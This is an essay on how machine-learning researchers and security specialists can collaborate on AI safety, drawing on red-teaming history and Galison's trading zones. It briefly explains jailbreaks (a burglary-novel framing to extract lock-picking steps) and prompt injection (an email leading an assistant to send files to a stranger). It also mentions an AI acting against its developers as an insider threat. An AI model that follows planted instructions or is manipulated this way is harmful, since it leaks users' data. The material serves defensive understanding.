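# How machine learning researchers and security specialists can work together on AI safety

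## The two communities and the ideas used to study them

Machine learning researchers and security specialists both look for dangerous failures in AI systems, often in the same systems. Machine learning (ML) researchers build, train, study or evaluate models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some work on alignment, the problem of getting a model to do what its developers intend. Security specialists defend or attack computer systems for a living. They include security engineers, cryptographers, penetration testers (who break into clients' systems with permission) and incident responders (who deal with break-ins after they happen). Collaboration between the two groups aims to combine knowledge of how models behave with knowledge of how attackers behave.

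ML researchers mostly come through graduate study in computer science, statistics or a neighbouring subject, and they publish at three large conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Security specialists have more varied backgrounds. Some hold the same degrees, but many of the older ones taught themselves by breaking into systems. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recount in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that hackers of the 1980s and 1990s took company jobs or set up consultancies, and that some kept up a clandestine life alongside the legitimate one. Academic security researchers publish at CCS, USENIX Security, NDSS and the Symposium on Security and Privacy. Work on protecting ML models appears in both sets of venues, though unevenly. *Landseer* (2026), a paper on such defences, draws on 54 works, 28 from the three ML conferences and seven from the four security ones, though one paper's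 selection may not represent the field.

Employers also want different things from the two groups. A university wants publications from an ML researcher, and an AI company wants models that do more or do it more reliably. A security specialist's employer wants to prevent losses. Two interview studies cited in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) suggest how these priorities affect what each group knows. Boenisch and colleagues interviewed 72 participants and concluded that ML practitioners had little awareness of security and privacy threats because they put functionality first. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most ML engineers and most incident responders lacked the skills to secure ML systems.

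The terms "safety" and "security" roughly match the division between the two communities. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from deliberate attack. The distinction is less clear when an AI system acts against its developers' wishes without any outsider prompting it, because the software itself is then the adversary. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares this situation to the insider threat, in which an employee turns on the firm.

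### Red teaming, from war games to language models

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary, to find failures before a real adversary does. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. Other accounts start later. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) connects the colour with the Soviet Union, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the American military's formal use of "red team" to the 1960s, when it was modelling Soviet behaviour. On either account, the exercise tested a plan and the assumptions of the people who had made it.

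Computer security adopted red teaming in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. "Tiger teams" did similar work for other organisations in the 1990s. The tests now covered a whole organisation, including its buildings and its staff, who might hold a door open for a stranger or click on the wrong link. Red teaming is broader than penetration testing, which looks for exploitable weaknesses in a given target. A red team may also test whether anyone notices the attack and how they respond.

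Red teaming then spread to AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested that red teaming AI technologies would be generally beneficial, and Microsoft set up an AI red team the same year. According to Singh and colleagues, Microsoft's team looked for offensive and false output as well as security holes. In 2022 Google DeepMind used a language model to generate test cases, and Anthropic asked crowdworkers to write prompts that drew harmful answers and let them decide what "harmful" meant. In August 2023, participants in a public contest at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, looked for 21 kinds of failure in models from eight developers.

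By then, red teaming meant, to many people, typing prompts into a model until it misbehaved. The target was now a model rather than an organisation, and the list of harms had expanded to include bias, falsehood and bad advice. Sinha and colleagues measured the split by reviewing 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. All of the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. However, none of the AI papers described scanning the surrounding software or making the preparations that a cyber red team makes with a system's owner. The review counted published papers, and companies may work differently in private.

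Some security specialists resent the borrowing of the term "red teaming" for AI work. One told Singh and colleagues that people in the trade say tests of fairness or transparency are "not really red-teaming". Another thought that much AI red teaming was ordinary checking that developers should have done before release. The complaint seems fair about the missing stages, but it is weaker as a claim about what the term properly means, since the older tradition already included devil's advocates and war games as well as attacks on computers. In practice there are now two trades. A cyber red team tests whole computer systems by imitating real attackers. An AI red team mostly probes models for harmful or unintended behaviour, although *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls that definition the "fuzzier" of the two.

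### Terms that both groups use

A threat model is a written statement of what someone wants to protect, who or what threatens it, what abilities the threat has, which routes it could take, and what the statement leaves out. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives an example in which attackers craft malicious model files to run code of their choice on a victim's system. This threat model does not cover a model that gives cruel advice to a teenager. The omission is not a defect as long as everyone using the threat model knows about it.

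A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to pick a lock, but explain it when the user asks for a scene in a burglary novel. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them. An assistant summarising a mailbox might read an email telling it to forward the owner's invoices to a stranger, and do so. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. A security practitioner interviewed by Singh and colleagues explained the underlying problem by comparison with network equipment, which keeps commands and data in separate channels. A language model receives both in the same stream of text, so it can treat data as a command.

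Three more terms concern testing. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks on a model that succeed under stated test conditions, so 30 successes in 200 attempts is a rate of 15 per cent. The figure means very little without those conditions, such as how many tries each attack was given and who judged success. Rules of engagement are what testers and owners agree beforehand about a test's scope, limits, legal protection and reporting. Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix a flaw, then publishing it after an agreed time.

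### Galison's problem

Two groups can share a vocabulary and still disagree about what counts as a finding. In *Trading Zone*, the historian of science Peter Galison describes this difficulty among the theorists, experimenters and instrument makers of twentieth-century physics. Each group had its own journals, conferences and circle of people who exchanged drafts, and its own idea of proof. Experimenters come to believe in an effect when it survives a change of sample or temperature, or when a stronger instrument shows it more directly. Theorists come to believe in an object when every attempt to remove it from the theory breaks a law they will not give up. For example, theorists found black holes almost impossible to avoid under widely different assumptions about matter, and could accept them before experimenters had anything to report.

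Thomas Kuhn, whose account of scientific revolutions dominated the subject, had argued that communities with different beliefs about what exists and how to find out cannot fully translate each other's claims. Kuhn meant mainly the two sides of a revolution, such as physics before and after Einstein. Galison saw that Kuhn's criteria also separated theorists from experimenters working in the same year, which implied that the two groups should hardly have been able to talk to each other. In a later essay, *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison describes being stuck at this point. He had wanted a picture of science as strong as a layered stone wall and had got "fragile, delaminating plywood".

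In the early 1900s Max Abraham, Hendrik Lorentz, Henri Poincaré and Albert Einstein held different theories of the electron and meant different things by its mass. Abraham and Lorentz held that the mass came entirely from the electron's own electromagnetic field. Einstein did not adopt that approach and started from measurements with clocks and rulers. Two experimenters, Kaufmann and Bucherer, measured the mass of fast electrons by deflecting them with electric and magnetic fields, and all four theorists accepted that the measurements bore on their theories. Lorentz took Kaufmann's results as a refutation and said he was "at the end of my Latin", meaning at a loss. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the work properly. These physicists never agreed on what mass was, but they agreed enough about photographic plates, fields and hot wires to argue over a result.

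Galison calls a setting like this a trading zone, where groups with different aims and beliefs exchange work without agreeing on what it ultimately means. He explains the key idea, incomplete coordination, with the example of a barter. One person trades a salt shaker for another's statuette, which may be a religious object to one of them and an ornament to the other. They don't have to agree on what the statuette is or what either object is for, only that one can be exchanged for the other. In physics, theorists provide predictions and experimenters provide results, and each side may think quite differently about what it has received. A security specialist could similarly give an ML researcher a list of prompts that break a model. The specialist may see the list as a vulnerability in a product, while the researcher may see it as training data.

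Traders also need a way to speak to one another, and Galison borrows from linguists who study border regions to describe it. The thinnest form is a jargon, a few terms that both sides use. In 1990 a group of mathematicians and a group of string theorists had barely a jargon in common. Both had calculated the number of curves of a certain kind on a certain surface, using methods that the other group found incomprehensible. The mathematicians got 2,682,549,425 and the string theorists got 317,206,375. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program and arrived at the string theorists' figure. At first that number was all the two groups had in common, but joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed.

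A pidgin is a fuller but still simplified language, made from parts of at least two others for a limited purpose. Galison's example from physics is a 1960s textbook by James Bjorken and Sidney Drell. The first volume, written for experimenters, gave rules for calculating what particles do when they collide; the second, for theorists, gave the proofs. Experimenters could use the rules without the theory behind them. A creole is a pidgin that has developed enough for people to be brought up in it, as students now are in biochemistry. A language may never reach the next stage. Some pidgins of the Korean War disappeared when the fighting ended, and "neutronics", a field that nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to found after 1945, barely developed.

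### Kinds of expertise, and objects in common

Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. The sociologist Harry Collins (2016) uses the term in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* for what people normally mean by expertise. A contributory expert in gravitational wave physics can do only one or two of the field's many jobs, such as building part of a detector or doing the calculations. Someone who can train a language model has contributory expertise in machine learning, and someone who can break into a well-defended network has it in security.

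Interactional expertise is fluency in the language and judgement of a field without the ability to do its work. Collins uses himself as an example. He spent more than 40 years among gravitational-wave physicists, including an intense decade from the mid-1990s when he travelled to most of their conferences. By the late 1990s he could discuss technical matters with them fluently, although he had never built apparatus or done a calculation. He insists that this is more than bluff, because it allows sound technical judgements, and calls it "walking the talk". Managers of large projects depend on interactional expertise, and so do peer reviewers, who have rarely practised everything they judge. Acquiring it takes long immersion in the field, because a newcomer who only reads the journals cannot tell which papers the specialists ignore. Other scholars dispute how much expertise a person can gain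 through talk without practice, and Collins has devised tests for it.

A boundary object is a document, model or other item that several groups recognise as the same thing but use in different ways. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the idea in 1989, in a study of specimens that amateurs in California collected to record the state's plants and animals. Professionals in different fields used the same specimens for different purposes. Galison treats this as an edge case of his own scheme, because people in a trading zone develop rules for combining what they exchange, whereas different groups can use the same specimens without such rules. The collections never became a field in their own right, as biochemistry did. That may not matter to machine learning researchers and security specialists with one job to finish, and a written threat model is an obvious candidate for a boundary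 object between them.

### Objections, and what the ideas can do

One of five objections Galison raises to his own idea is that "trade" suggests a bargain between equals and so hides power. He replies that influence runs in both directions even when the parties are unequal. In the wartime radar laboratories, for example, eminent theorists learned habits of calculation from radio engineers of much lower standing and used them in their purest work. He also cites a suggestion from linguistics that the weaker group often supplies a mixed language's grammar and the stronger group its words. But he grants that inequality could in principle be so great that the weaker group has no influence on the stronger.

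The reply shows that exchange is possible when one side has more power, but not that the exchange is fair or that the stronger side listens to what it doesn't want to hear. An AI company that decides who may test its model and what they may publish has power over those testers. The radio engineers' colleagues had little reason to use that kind of power against them, since both groups needed working radar.

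Another objection is that if everything is a mixture, the idea of a trading zone explains nothing. Galison answers that the idea applies only where practices "travel in packs", so that people who share a method also tend to share values and a sense of what a proof is. Whether they do has to be checked in each case. In nineteenth-century physics they often did not. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, for example, was neither a theorist nor an experimenter in the modern sense. ML researchers and security specialists seem to meet the condition on the whole, given their separate conferences and the gap between their two literatures on red teaming. But some people publish in both places and do both kinds of work, and a team made up of them would not be a trading zone.

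Where the description fits, the two groups can start collaborating without a common philosophy of risk, but they need to agree on a limited set of things to exchange and have enough shared language to handle them. Galison cites a study by Boyd Fuller of disputes over water in California and Florida. In the Everglades, regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farmers had "exploded" in some of their early attempts to deal with one another. They later negotiated over a restricted set of recommendations on water management without giving up their values.

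Galison's evidence is historical, and most of his cases are collaborations he selected after they had succeeded. They show how a joint language can form, but they don't test whether forming one will make the next project succeed. He calls the trading zone "a set of tools, not a doctrine", and he leaves open why some disputes move forward in this way while other attempts fail, which is the question that matters most to anyone setting up a collaboration.

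## Finding out where the two communities disagree

ML researchers and security specialists should find out what they disagree about before they begin joint work. Five differences are common enough to look for, though a given pair of colleagues may have only some of them.

### Average performance and the worst case

An ML researcher usually judges a model by how well it does across a large set of test examples, while a security specialist wants to know about the worst input anyone could send. Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of fraudulent invoices in a test. The researcher correctly reports that the filter is good. The specialist asks what the other 1 per cent have in common, and is also correct that the filter is nearly useless against a fraudster who works that out and sends only invoices like those.

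Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers. Most tested their models with standard summary scores. Some also tried to break their models by hand, but they were looking for honest mistakes, such as negative numbers or odd formats. Only one had proactively tested a model against attacks aimed at the model itself.

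Some defences make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the same difference affects how much accuracy people will give up for a defence. One participant said that a bank would not accept the loss and that the security staff would have to adapt. Another thought customers would accept it if the alternative was the collapse of the project.

ML researchers who specialise in attacks look for worst cases, but they usually average the results. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes a convention of calling a model "robust" if it correctly classifies a certain percentage of test items after an adversary has altered them. A security specialist who hears that a model is robust may think that attacks on it fail.

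### Success rates and damage

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who make or use collections of prompts for red teaming language models. Twenty saw the work as searching a vast space of possible prompts, and the usual measures of a good search were its attack success rate and how much of the space it covered. The other two saw the work as detecting bad content, such as hate speech.

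Neither approach measures what happens after the model gives a bad answer. Sinha and colleagues report that jailbreak research has been criticised for valuing small gains in success rate over real harm, and for ignoring whether an attacker could have found the same material with a web search. An ML researcher might raise a jailbreak's success rate from 60 to 75 per cent and present this as a serious finding. A security specialist may not consider it a finding if the jailbreak produces a lock-picking guide that is already online. The specialist might then report a single email that got an assistant to send a customer's file to a stranger, and the researcher might ask whether one case is enough evidence.

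Researchers also tend to leave out the attacker's labour. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, past a detector. The team that sent the detector the fewest queries won, with 320, but it was the last to submit a solution. The third-placed team needed 608 queries and was the first to submit. Submission order is at best a rough guide to effort, but an attacker short of time might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

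One advantage of success rates is that two laboratories can measure them in the same way. Damage depends on what a model can reach once it is part of a product, which a researcher who has only the model can't know.

### The model and the system around it

An ML researcher often studies a model alone, whereas a security specialist studies everything an attacker could touch. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers, each mixing machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that depend on sending many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. A researcher who fools a copy of the last layer's model in a laboratory has learned something about the model, but a security specialist may call the result irrelevant because a spammer would also have to get past every other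 layer.

Some people make the opposite mistake and assume that protecting the system protects the model. An attacker can craft inputs that fool a model without inside access. But one participant in the study by Mink and colleagues believed that an attacker would have to break into their firm's servers first, even though the firm let outsiders query its models. Another, who worked in banking, relied on the security team as a first line of defence, although a dishonest client could extract data through ordinary queries.

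Published work on red teaming divides along the same line. In the comparison of 99 AI papers with 69 cyber papers by Sinha and colleagues, which uses counts from an earlier systematic review, only the AI papers describe attacks on AI components. The cyber papers cover more of the stages of a test, and the AI papers never mention four of them:

- pre-engagement, when testers and owners agree on terms
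- scanning, when testers look for ways in
- vulnerability analysis, when they work out which weaknesses matter
- cyber exploitation, when they attack the ordinary software

A count of papers does not measure how often teams do these things. Researchers publish new work, so they are unlikely to write up a routine scan of a server. Some may have had only a model to test, with no surrounding system to scan. Companies keep much of their testing confidential, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited agreed to an interview. The clean split over AI components may also be partly due to how the reviewers sorted the papers, if they classified any paper about attacking an AI component as AI red teaming. The counts are good evidence that the two groups write about different things, but weaker evidence that their practices differ.

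In *AI Red Teaming*, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, treats AI evaluation as part of software testing and urges AI evaluators to learn from that field's four decades of practice. A joint team can follow that advice without deciding whether the two kinds of red team should merge.

### Accidents and adversaries

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* illustrates this difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line might corrupt it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation and notices if the numbers differ. This works well against noise, but an attacker, Eve, can change the message and attach a new checksum. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob have. In both cases Bob risks receiving an altered message, but a defence against accidents does not stop someone who knows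 how it works.

Tests can mislead in the same way. An ML researcher might run an email assistant on 10,000 ordinary messages and find that it never follows an instruction it shouldn't. That is evidence about accidents, but the security specialist will point out that none of the people who wrote those messages was trying to trick the assistant. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* reports a related view from some experts that typing awkward prompts into a model is more like stress testing than traditional cyber red teaming.

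Security specialists can make mistakes here too. A specialist who always starts by asking who would want to cause a failure may dismiss failures that need no attacker, such as an assistant deleting a folder because it misread a request.

Whether a problem comes from noise or from an attacker also affects how long a fix lasts. Noise doesn't change when an engineer adds a checksum, but attackers respond to defences. Mink and colleagues describe a series of proposed defences that worked against known attacks and then failed against attackers who took the defence into account.

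### A published result and a fixed product

Researchers usually consider their work finished when other people can read the result and repeat it, while security specialists consider theirs finished when nobody can exploit the flaw or the system's owner has knowingly accepted it. So a researcher may send a company a paper and think the matter is closed, while the company waits for a report that names the affected version and gives steps to reproduce the failure.

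Several participants in the study by Mink and colleagues found papers hard to use. One said that papers presented a "cool new technique" but seldom described its practical effect, and another found that reproducing published results was never straightforward. Only half of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed came with public source code.

Researchers disagree about which red-teaming work matters most. One person told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that rewriting prompts to get past a model's defences contributed little to technology, although a company might badly want to know which prompts work. Another cared most about fixing the flaws after red teaming.

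Even a disclosure that leads to a repair may help only one company's users. Sinha and colleagues describe a method for extracting training data from models. Its discoverers reported it to OpenAI, which patched the flaw, but Google later released models that had the same flaw. Some flaws in models have no complete fix, and for those the two sides also need to agree on what would count as "finished".

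### Words that hide the differences

People can disagree for some time without noticing because they use the same words with different meanings. "Safety" is probably the worst case. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* uses the word only for unintended harm, but notes that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also includes malicious use. The software developers interviewed for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) took "AI safety" to mean local engineering problems such as invented facts, privacy leaks, bias and unreliability. The table gives common meanings, though usage varies within each group.

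| Word | Often, in machine learning | Often, in security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Keeping a model from causing harm, sometimes including deliberate misuse | Protection from accidents, as distinct from attacks |
| Attack | A method of making a model fail, even if it exists only in a laboratory | Something a person does to a system for a purpose, or a rehearsal of it |
| Robustness | The share of altered or unfamiliar inputs that a model still handles correctly | A system's ability to keep working while someone attacks it |
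| Risk | In learning theory, a model's expected error; in alignment work, often a catastrophe | The likelihood that someone exploits a weakness, weighed with the harm |
| Threat model | Limits on how an attacker may alter an input, such as how far each pixel may change | An account of who might attack, why, with what resources and by which routes |

### The dispute over gradients

In July 2022, at a research seminar on the security of machine learning, attendees from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". Academics had by then written thousands of papers about attacks on ML models, many of which relied on computing gradients. A gradient measures how much a model's output changes for a small change in each part of its input. Someone who can compute it knows which pixels of an image to alter, and in which direction, to fool the model with very little visible change. Apruzzese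 and colleagues, several of whom attended the seminar, set out to check whether criminals use gradients this way.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" reports a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, that found no incident involving gradients. It also examines data from a security company's phishing detector, which had been unsure about some 9,000 pages in a single month. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Among a small set of the others, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades. The paper also reviews 88 papers on attacking and defending ML models, out of 1,549 published at the four main security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave an attack's cost in money, and none counted human effort.

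Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against sophisticated ones. Two later papers make similar points. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" cases and noted that academics had staged some of them without malice, leaving it unclear who else would want to carry out such attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the complaint to network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders can't see these systems' gradients, and the designers never meant outsiders to query them.

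The phishing data are limited as evidence because they cover only pages the detector was unsure about. A page built with gradients might have made the detector confidently wrong, and would then be missing from the sample. In their presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues answer their own question about real attackers with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Attacks on models are also hard to notice, and none of the 21 practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks.

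ML researchers have other reasons to study attacks that nobody yet uses. One is that an attack using gradients gives a quick estimate of what a persistent attacker might eventually achieve by guessing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who repeatedly makes random changes to a file and keeps the best one each time. A researcher can use the gradient to find promising changes sooner. Attackers also may not need access to the target's gradients, because they can practise on a model of their own, and an input that fools one model often fools another.

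The two communities may also disagree about timing. Cryptographers start to retire an algorithm while the best attack on it still needs more computing power than anyone has, because replacing an algorithm takes years. Attacks on ML models may also become easier. Sinha and colleagues noted in 2025 that real attackers were already using AI for parts of their work, and methods that now need a specialist may soon not need one.

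Much of the dispute is about which decision the research should inform. A bank choosing what to repair this quarter should probably start with the tricks criminals already use, and Apruzzese and colleagues make a good case that a defence can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge. But a developer who wants to know whether a defence would hold against a determined attacker learns little from attackers who haven't tried to break it. The 88 papers came from security conferences, so the dispute is partly a complaint by practitioners about academics in general, and not only a quarrel between the two communities.

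### How much of the trouble is culture

Mink and colleagues wanted to know why companies so rarely defended their models, and much of what they found had little to do with beliefs about risk or proof. They recruited participants through the freelancing site Upwork and did not mention security in the advertisement. Nearly half the participants did not know about attacks on ML models, and only one had put a defence in place. The study sorts the barriers into three groups:

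- **Exposure.** Courses, clients and employers almost never required people to learn about such attacks, and the research papers were hard to follow.
- **Assessment.** People could not tell how vulnerable their models were, and several misunderstood what an attacker would need.
- **Implementation.** Deadlines, budgets and the fear of losing accuracy worked against defences, and often nobody was responsible for them.

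ML teams also worked apart from security teams. One participant had never done a project with the security team and said the two lived in "two different sets of worlds". Only one participant, who worked in defence intelligence, had colleagues with expertise in both fields. Introducing each group to the other's ideas would help people who have never heard of an attack on a model, but not those whose managers allow no time for defences.

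These interviews, published in August 2023, are now dated. Most of the participants built forecasting or classification models, and freelancers may not be typical of the profession.

Newer studies are small. The 2026 paper *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* includes a survey of 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a women's cybersecurity conference in 2023. Concern about attacks on ML was linked to a background in security but not to one in ML. However, the p-values (the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed) were 0.017 and 0.035 for security and 0.101 and 0.056 for ML, against a customary limit of 0.05. With 12 people, one different answer could move a result across that limit.

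Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute their participants' ideas of red teaming to their training, but the numbers fit this only loosely. Of the 22 participants, 14 described themselves as experts in language models or language processing, yet only two took the approach that the study associates with language processing. Fifteen were PhD students, and the study excluded work on security exploits, so it mostly shows how one community thinks.

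For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, and traced many of their difficulties to resistance and inertia inside organisations. They also point out that companies have a reason to keep results quiet, because publishing them could damage their reputation. Senior security experts are harder to reach. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), researchers from the AI security company Irregular and the research institute RAND asked 30 experts for interviews and interviewed five.

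None of these newer studies asked the same questions of an ML team and a security team working on the same system, so a group that wants to know where its own members disagree will have to ask them.

### A one-hour diagnostic

The exercise needs at least one person from each side and a system that both know. Everyone spends 20 minutes writing short answers alone, because people who answer aloud tend to follow whoever speaks first or is most senior. They then compare answers for 30 minutes and spend the last 10 minutes listing the differences. The questions are based on the disagreements above, and nobody has tested how well they measure disagreement.

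1. What is the worst thing this system could do, and who would suffer?
2. What would most likely cause it: an attacker, an ordinary user or the model by itself?
3. Which parts of the system would you test, and which would you leave out?
4. What test result would make you delay the release?
5. How much time, money and access should we assume an attacker has?
6. When is your own work on a flaw finished?
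7. What do you mean by "safe", "robust" and "attack"?
8. What stops you from running the test you would most like to run?

Suppose the system is an assistant that reads a company's email and can send files. An ML researcher might answer the fourth question: "If more than 5 per cent of our 400 test emails make it follow hidden instructions. One failure could be chance." A security specialist might answer: "One email that gets a customer's file sent outside the company, if I can repeat it tomorrow."

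Suppose that eight of the 400 emails succeed and that one of them gets a file sent out. The researcher would release the assistant because the success rate is only 2 per cent, and the specialist would not because a file leaked. But their answers show that both care whether a failure will repeat. They could agree to rerun every successful email, report the worst confirmed outcome next to the rate, and delay the release if any leak happens twice.

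Other disagreements need different remedies. If two people mean different things by a word, they can write down a definition. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether outsiders can query the model, someone can look it up. If they disagree about how much harm is acceptable, whoever is responsible for the product should decide. Answers to the last question may have nothing to do with either community's habits. If someone writes that the legal department forbids the test, or that nobody will pay for it, the next step should be to talk to a manager who can change that.

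## Choosing how closely the two groups work together

Once ML researchers and security specialists know what they disagree about, someone has to decide how closely they will work together. They can form one team, keep separate teams that exchange people or documents, or meet only when a regulator requires it. Working more closely is not always better, because it takes time from each group's own work, and a group that adopts too many of its partner's habits may lose the skills that made it a useful partner.

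### Four kinds of trading zone

Galison's idea of a trading zone covers most of these arrangements, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them. In 2007 Harry Collins, Robert Evans and Michael Gorman divided trading zones into four kinds, based on whether the groups cooperate willingly or under coercion and whether they become alike or stay different.

| | The groups become alike | The groups stay different |
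| --- | --- | --- |
| **Willing** | Interlanguage | Fractionated |
| **Coerced** | Subversive | Enforced |

Collins, Evans and Gorman wrote about collaboration between disciplines in general. The AI counterparts below apply their scheme but do not come from their paper.

In an interlanguage trading zone, the groups willingly develop a joint language and gradually become one community, as chemists and biologists did in biochemistry. In AI work, this would probably be a merged team, in which ML researchers and security specialists share a manager and a list of things to test. After some years it might hire people who have only ever tested AI systems. Such a team wastes little time on misunderstandings, but it could lose touch with both fields.

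In a fractionated trading zone, the groups cooperate willingly but remain distinct. They may rely on go-betweens with interactional expertise, such as an ML researcher who has spent a year attending the security team's meetings, or on boundary objects, such as a file of test results that both teams read and add to. *Life in the Trading Zone* (Kellogg, Orlikowski and Yates, 2006) describes something like the second arrangement at an interactive marketing organisation. Its members worked fast and under uncertainty, and coordinated by making their work visible and legible to one another and continually revising it.

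The marketing organisation's projects were fairly repetitive, so Lenfle and Söderlund (2019), in *Large-Scale Innovative Projects as Temporary Trading Zones*, doubt that such methods are enough when the work is new. The same limit probably applies to AI testing. Two teams that retest an email assistant every month can coordinate through a shared file, but teams testing a kind of system that neither has seen before don't yet know what the file should contain.

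In an enforced trading zone, someone makes the groups deal with each other, and each keeps its own ways. In AI, an example would be a test required by a regulator. The company's researchers give the outside testers the access that the law requires and answer their questions, but may not volunteer information the testers should have asked for. People can still learn from each other under coercion. Galison describes how colonial police in what is now Papua New Guinea adopted Motu, a simplified trading language, and expanded it for their own purposes. Some of the men they arrested had high standing at home and took the language back to their villages. Engineers who have to explain their model to inspectors every year may also start to use the inspectors' terms among themselves.

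In a subversive trading zone, one group's methods displace the other's. In AI work, this could go either way. If a company accepts findings only as attack success rates, its security specialists may end up running lists of prompts and stop looking for the one email that makes the system leak a file. If it accepts findings only on a form for software flaws, which asks for the affected version and the attacker's route, its ML researchers may stop reporting failures that have no attacker. Either could happen without anyone intending it. Displacement can also be an improvement, for example when ML researchers who have been careless with customers' data adopt the security team's rules for storing it.

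A collaboration can change from one kind to another. For decades, government scientists in the north-eastern United States estimated fish stocks by towing a net, and fishers complained that the net missed fish. In 2002 the government admitted that its staff had mismeasured the cables that towed the net, an error that a fisher had reported two years earlier. Members of Congress pressed the scientists to listen to the fishers, and from 2003 a panel of fishers and scientists designed a new net together. The scientists then decided to test a simpler version that the panel had not designed, and it performed badly, as the fishers had predicted. The panel continued after that dispute, but some fishers later left because they felt that the scientists did not value their knowledge. The panel ended in 2008.

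The scientists thought they had been open about the simpler net, since they had told the panel about the test beforehand. The fishers thought the scientists had taken over. So the two sides may disagree about which kind of trading zone they are in, and a manager who wants to know which it is should ask the side with less power.

### Building radar at MIT

The Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, was a wartime project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to build radar, which detects ships and aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes. British scientists had invented a device that produced microwaves (very short radio waves) at the right frequency for effective radar. According to Galison, Lee DuBridge agreed to lead the project on 16 October 1940, and a core group had moved into a single room by the end of the month.

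The physicists in the group understood electric and magnetic fields, which Maxwell's equations describe. The radio engineers understood circuits, and had simple rules for calculating the voltages and currents in a network of resistors, coils and capacitors without working out the fields around each part.

The rules apply when each part is much smaller than the wavelength. They work for ordinary radio waves, which are metres long or longer. Microwaves are about as long as the parts, so resistors, copper wires and cylindrical capacitors radiated the energy away. Designers of microwave equipment instead carried the waves in hollow metal pipes called waveguides. The engineers' rules did not cover what happened when a wave met a gap, a ridge or a divider inside a pipe. Maxwell's equations did in principle, but each new shape posed a mathematical problem too hard for the methods physicists had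 before the war.

Julian Schwinger, a theorist who later won a Nobel Prize, worked on this problem with colleagues. They first derived rules from Maxwell's equations, but these rules turned out to be too complicated. Schwinger then borrowed a technique that engineers used for devices such as loudspeakers. A loudspeaker turns current into movement and movement into sound, which is difficult to calculate, but an amplifier designer needs to know only how the loudspeaker affects the current. So the designer replaces the loudspeaker, on paper, with a few electrical components that would have the same effect, called its equivalent circuit.

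The same technique works for waveguides. Suppose an engineer fixes a thin metal plate with a slot in it across a pipe. The field near the plate is complicated, but further away the engineer needs to know only how the plate changes the waves that come back and the waves that go on. A single component connected across an ordinary electrical line can have the same effect. A theorist does the difficult calculation once for each shape and size of slot and reports the component's strength as a number, *b*. If the plate absorbs no energy and nothing further along the pipe sends the wave back, the share of the power that the plate reflects is

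*b*² / (4 + *b*²)

A plate with a *b* of 1 reflects 20 per cent of the power, and one with a *b* of 2 reflects half. An engineer could combine many such components with ordinary algebra, without solving Maxwell's equations. The theorists knew exactly which features of the field each component represented.

Galison insists that this was not translation, because neither group had used these equivalents before. Voltage, current and resistance had no simple meaning inside a waveguide. Schwinger's glossary matched quantities theorists had just calculated to hardware engineers had just built. The physicists also learned from it. In 1947 Schwinger took a similar approach to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, and put details that no experiment could yet reach into a few parameters, a method the physicist Paul Dirac never accepted.

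The laboratory's seating plan helped by grouping people according to the part of the radar set they were building, such as the receiver or the antenna. One electrical engineer sat beside a physicist who had studied cosmic rays, and another, who had recorded sound for the film company MGM, shared a corner with two physicists. The theorists had no desks there at first and visited as consultants. An experimental physicist said at the time that sitting together was better than seminars, which seldom went into enough detail, and reports, which were either too detailed or "simply unread".

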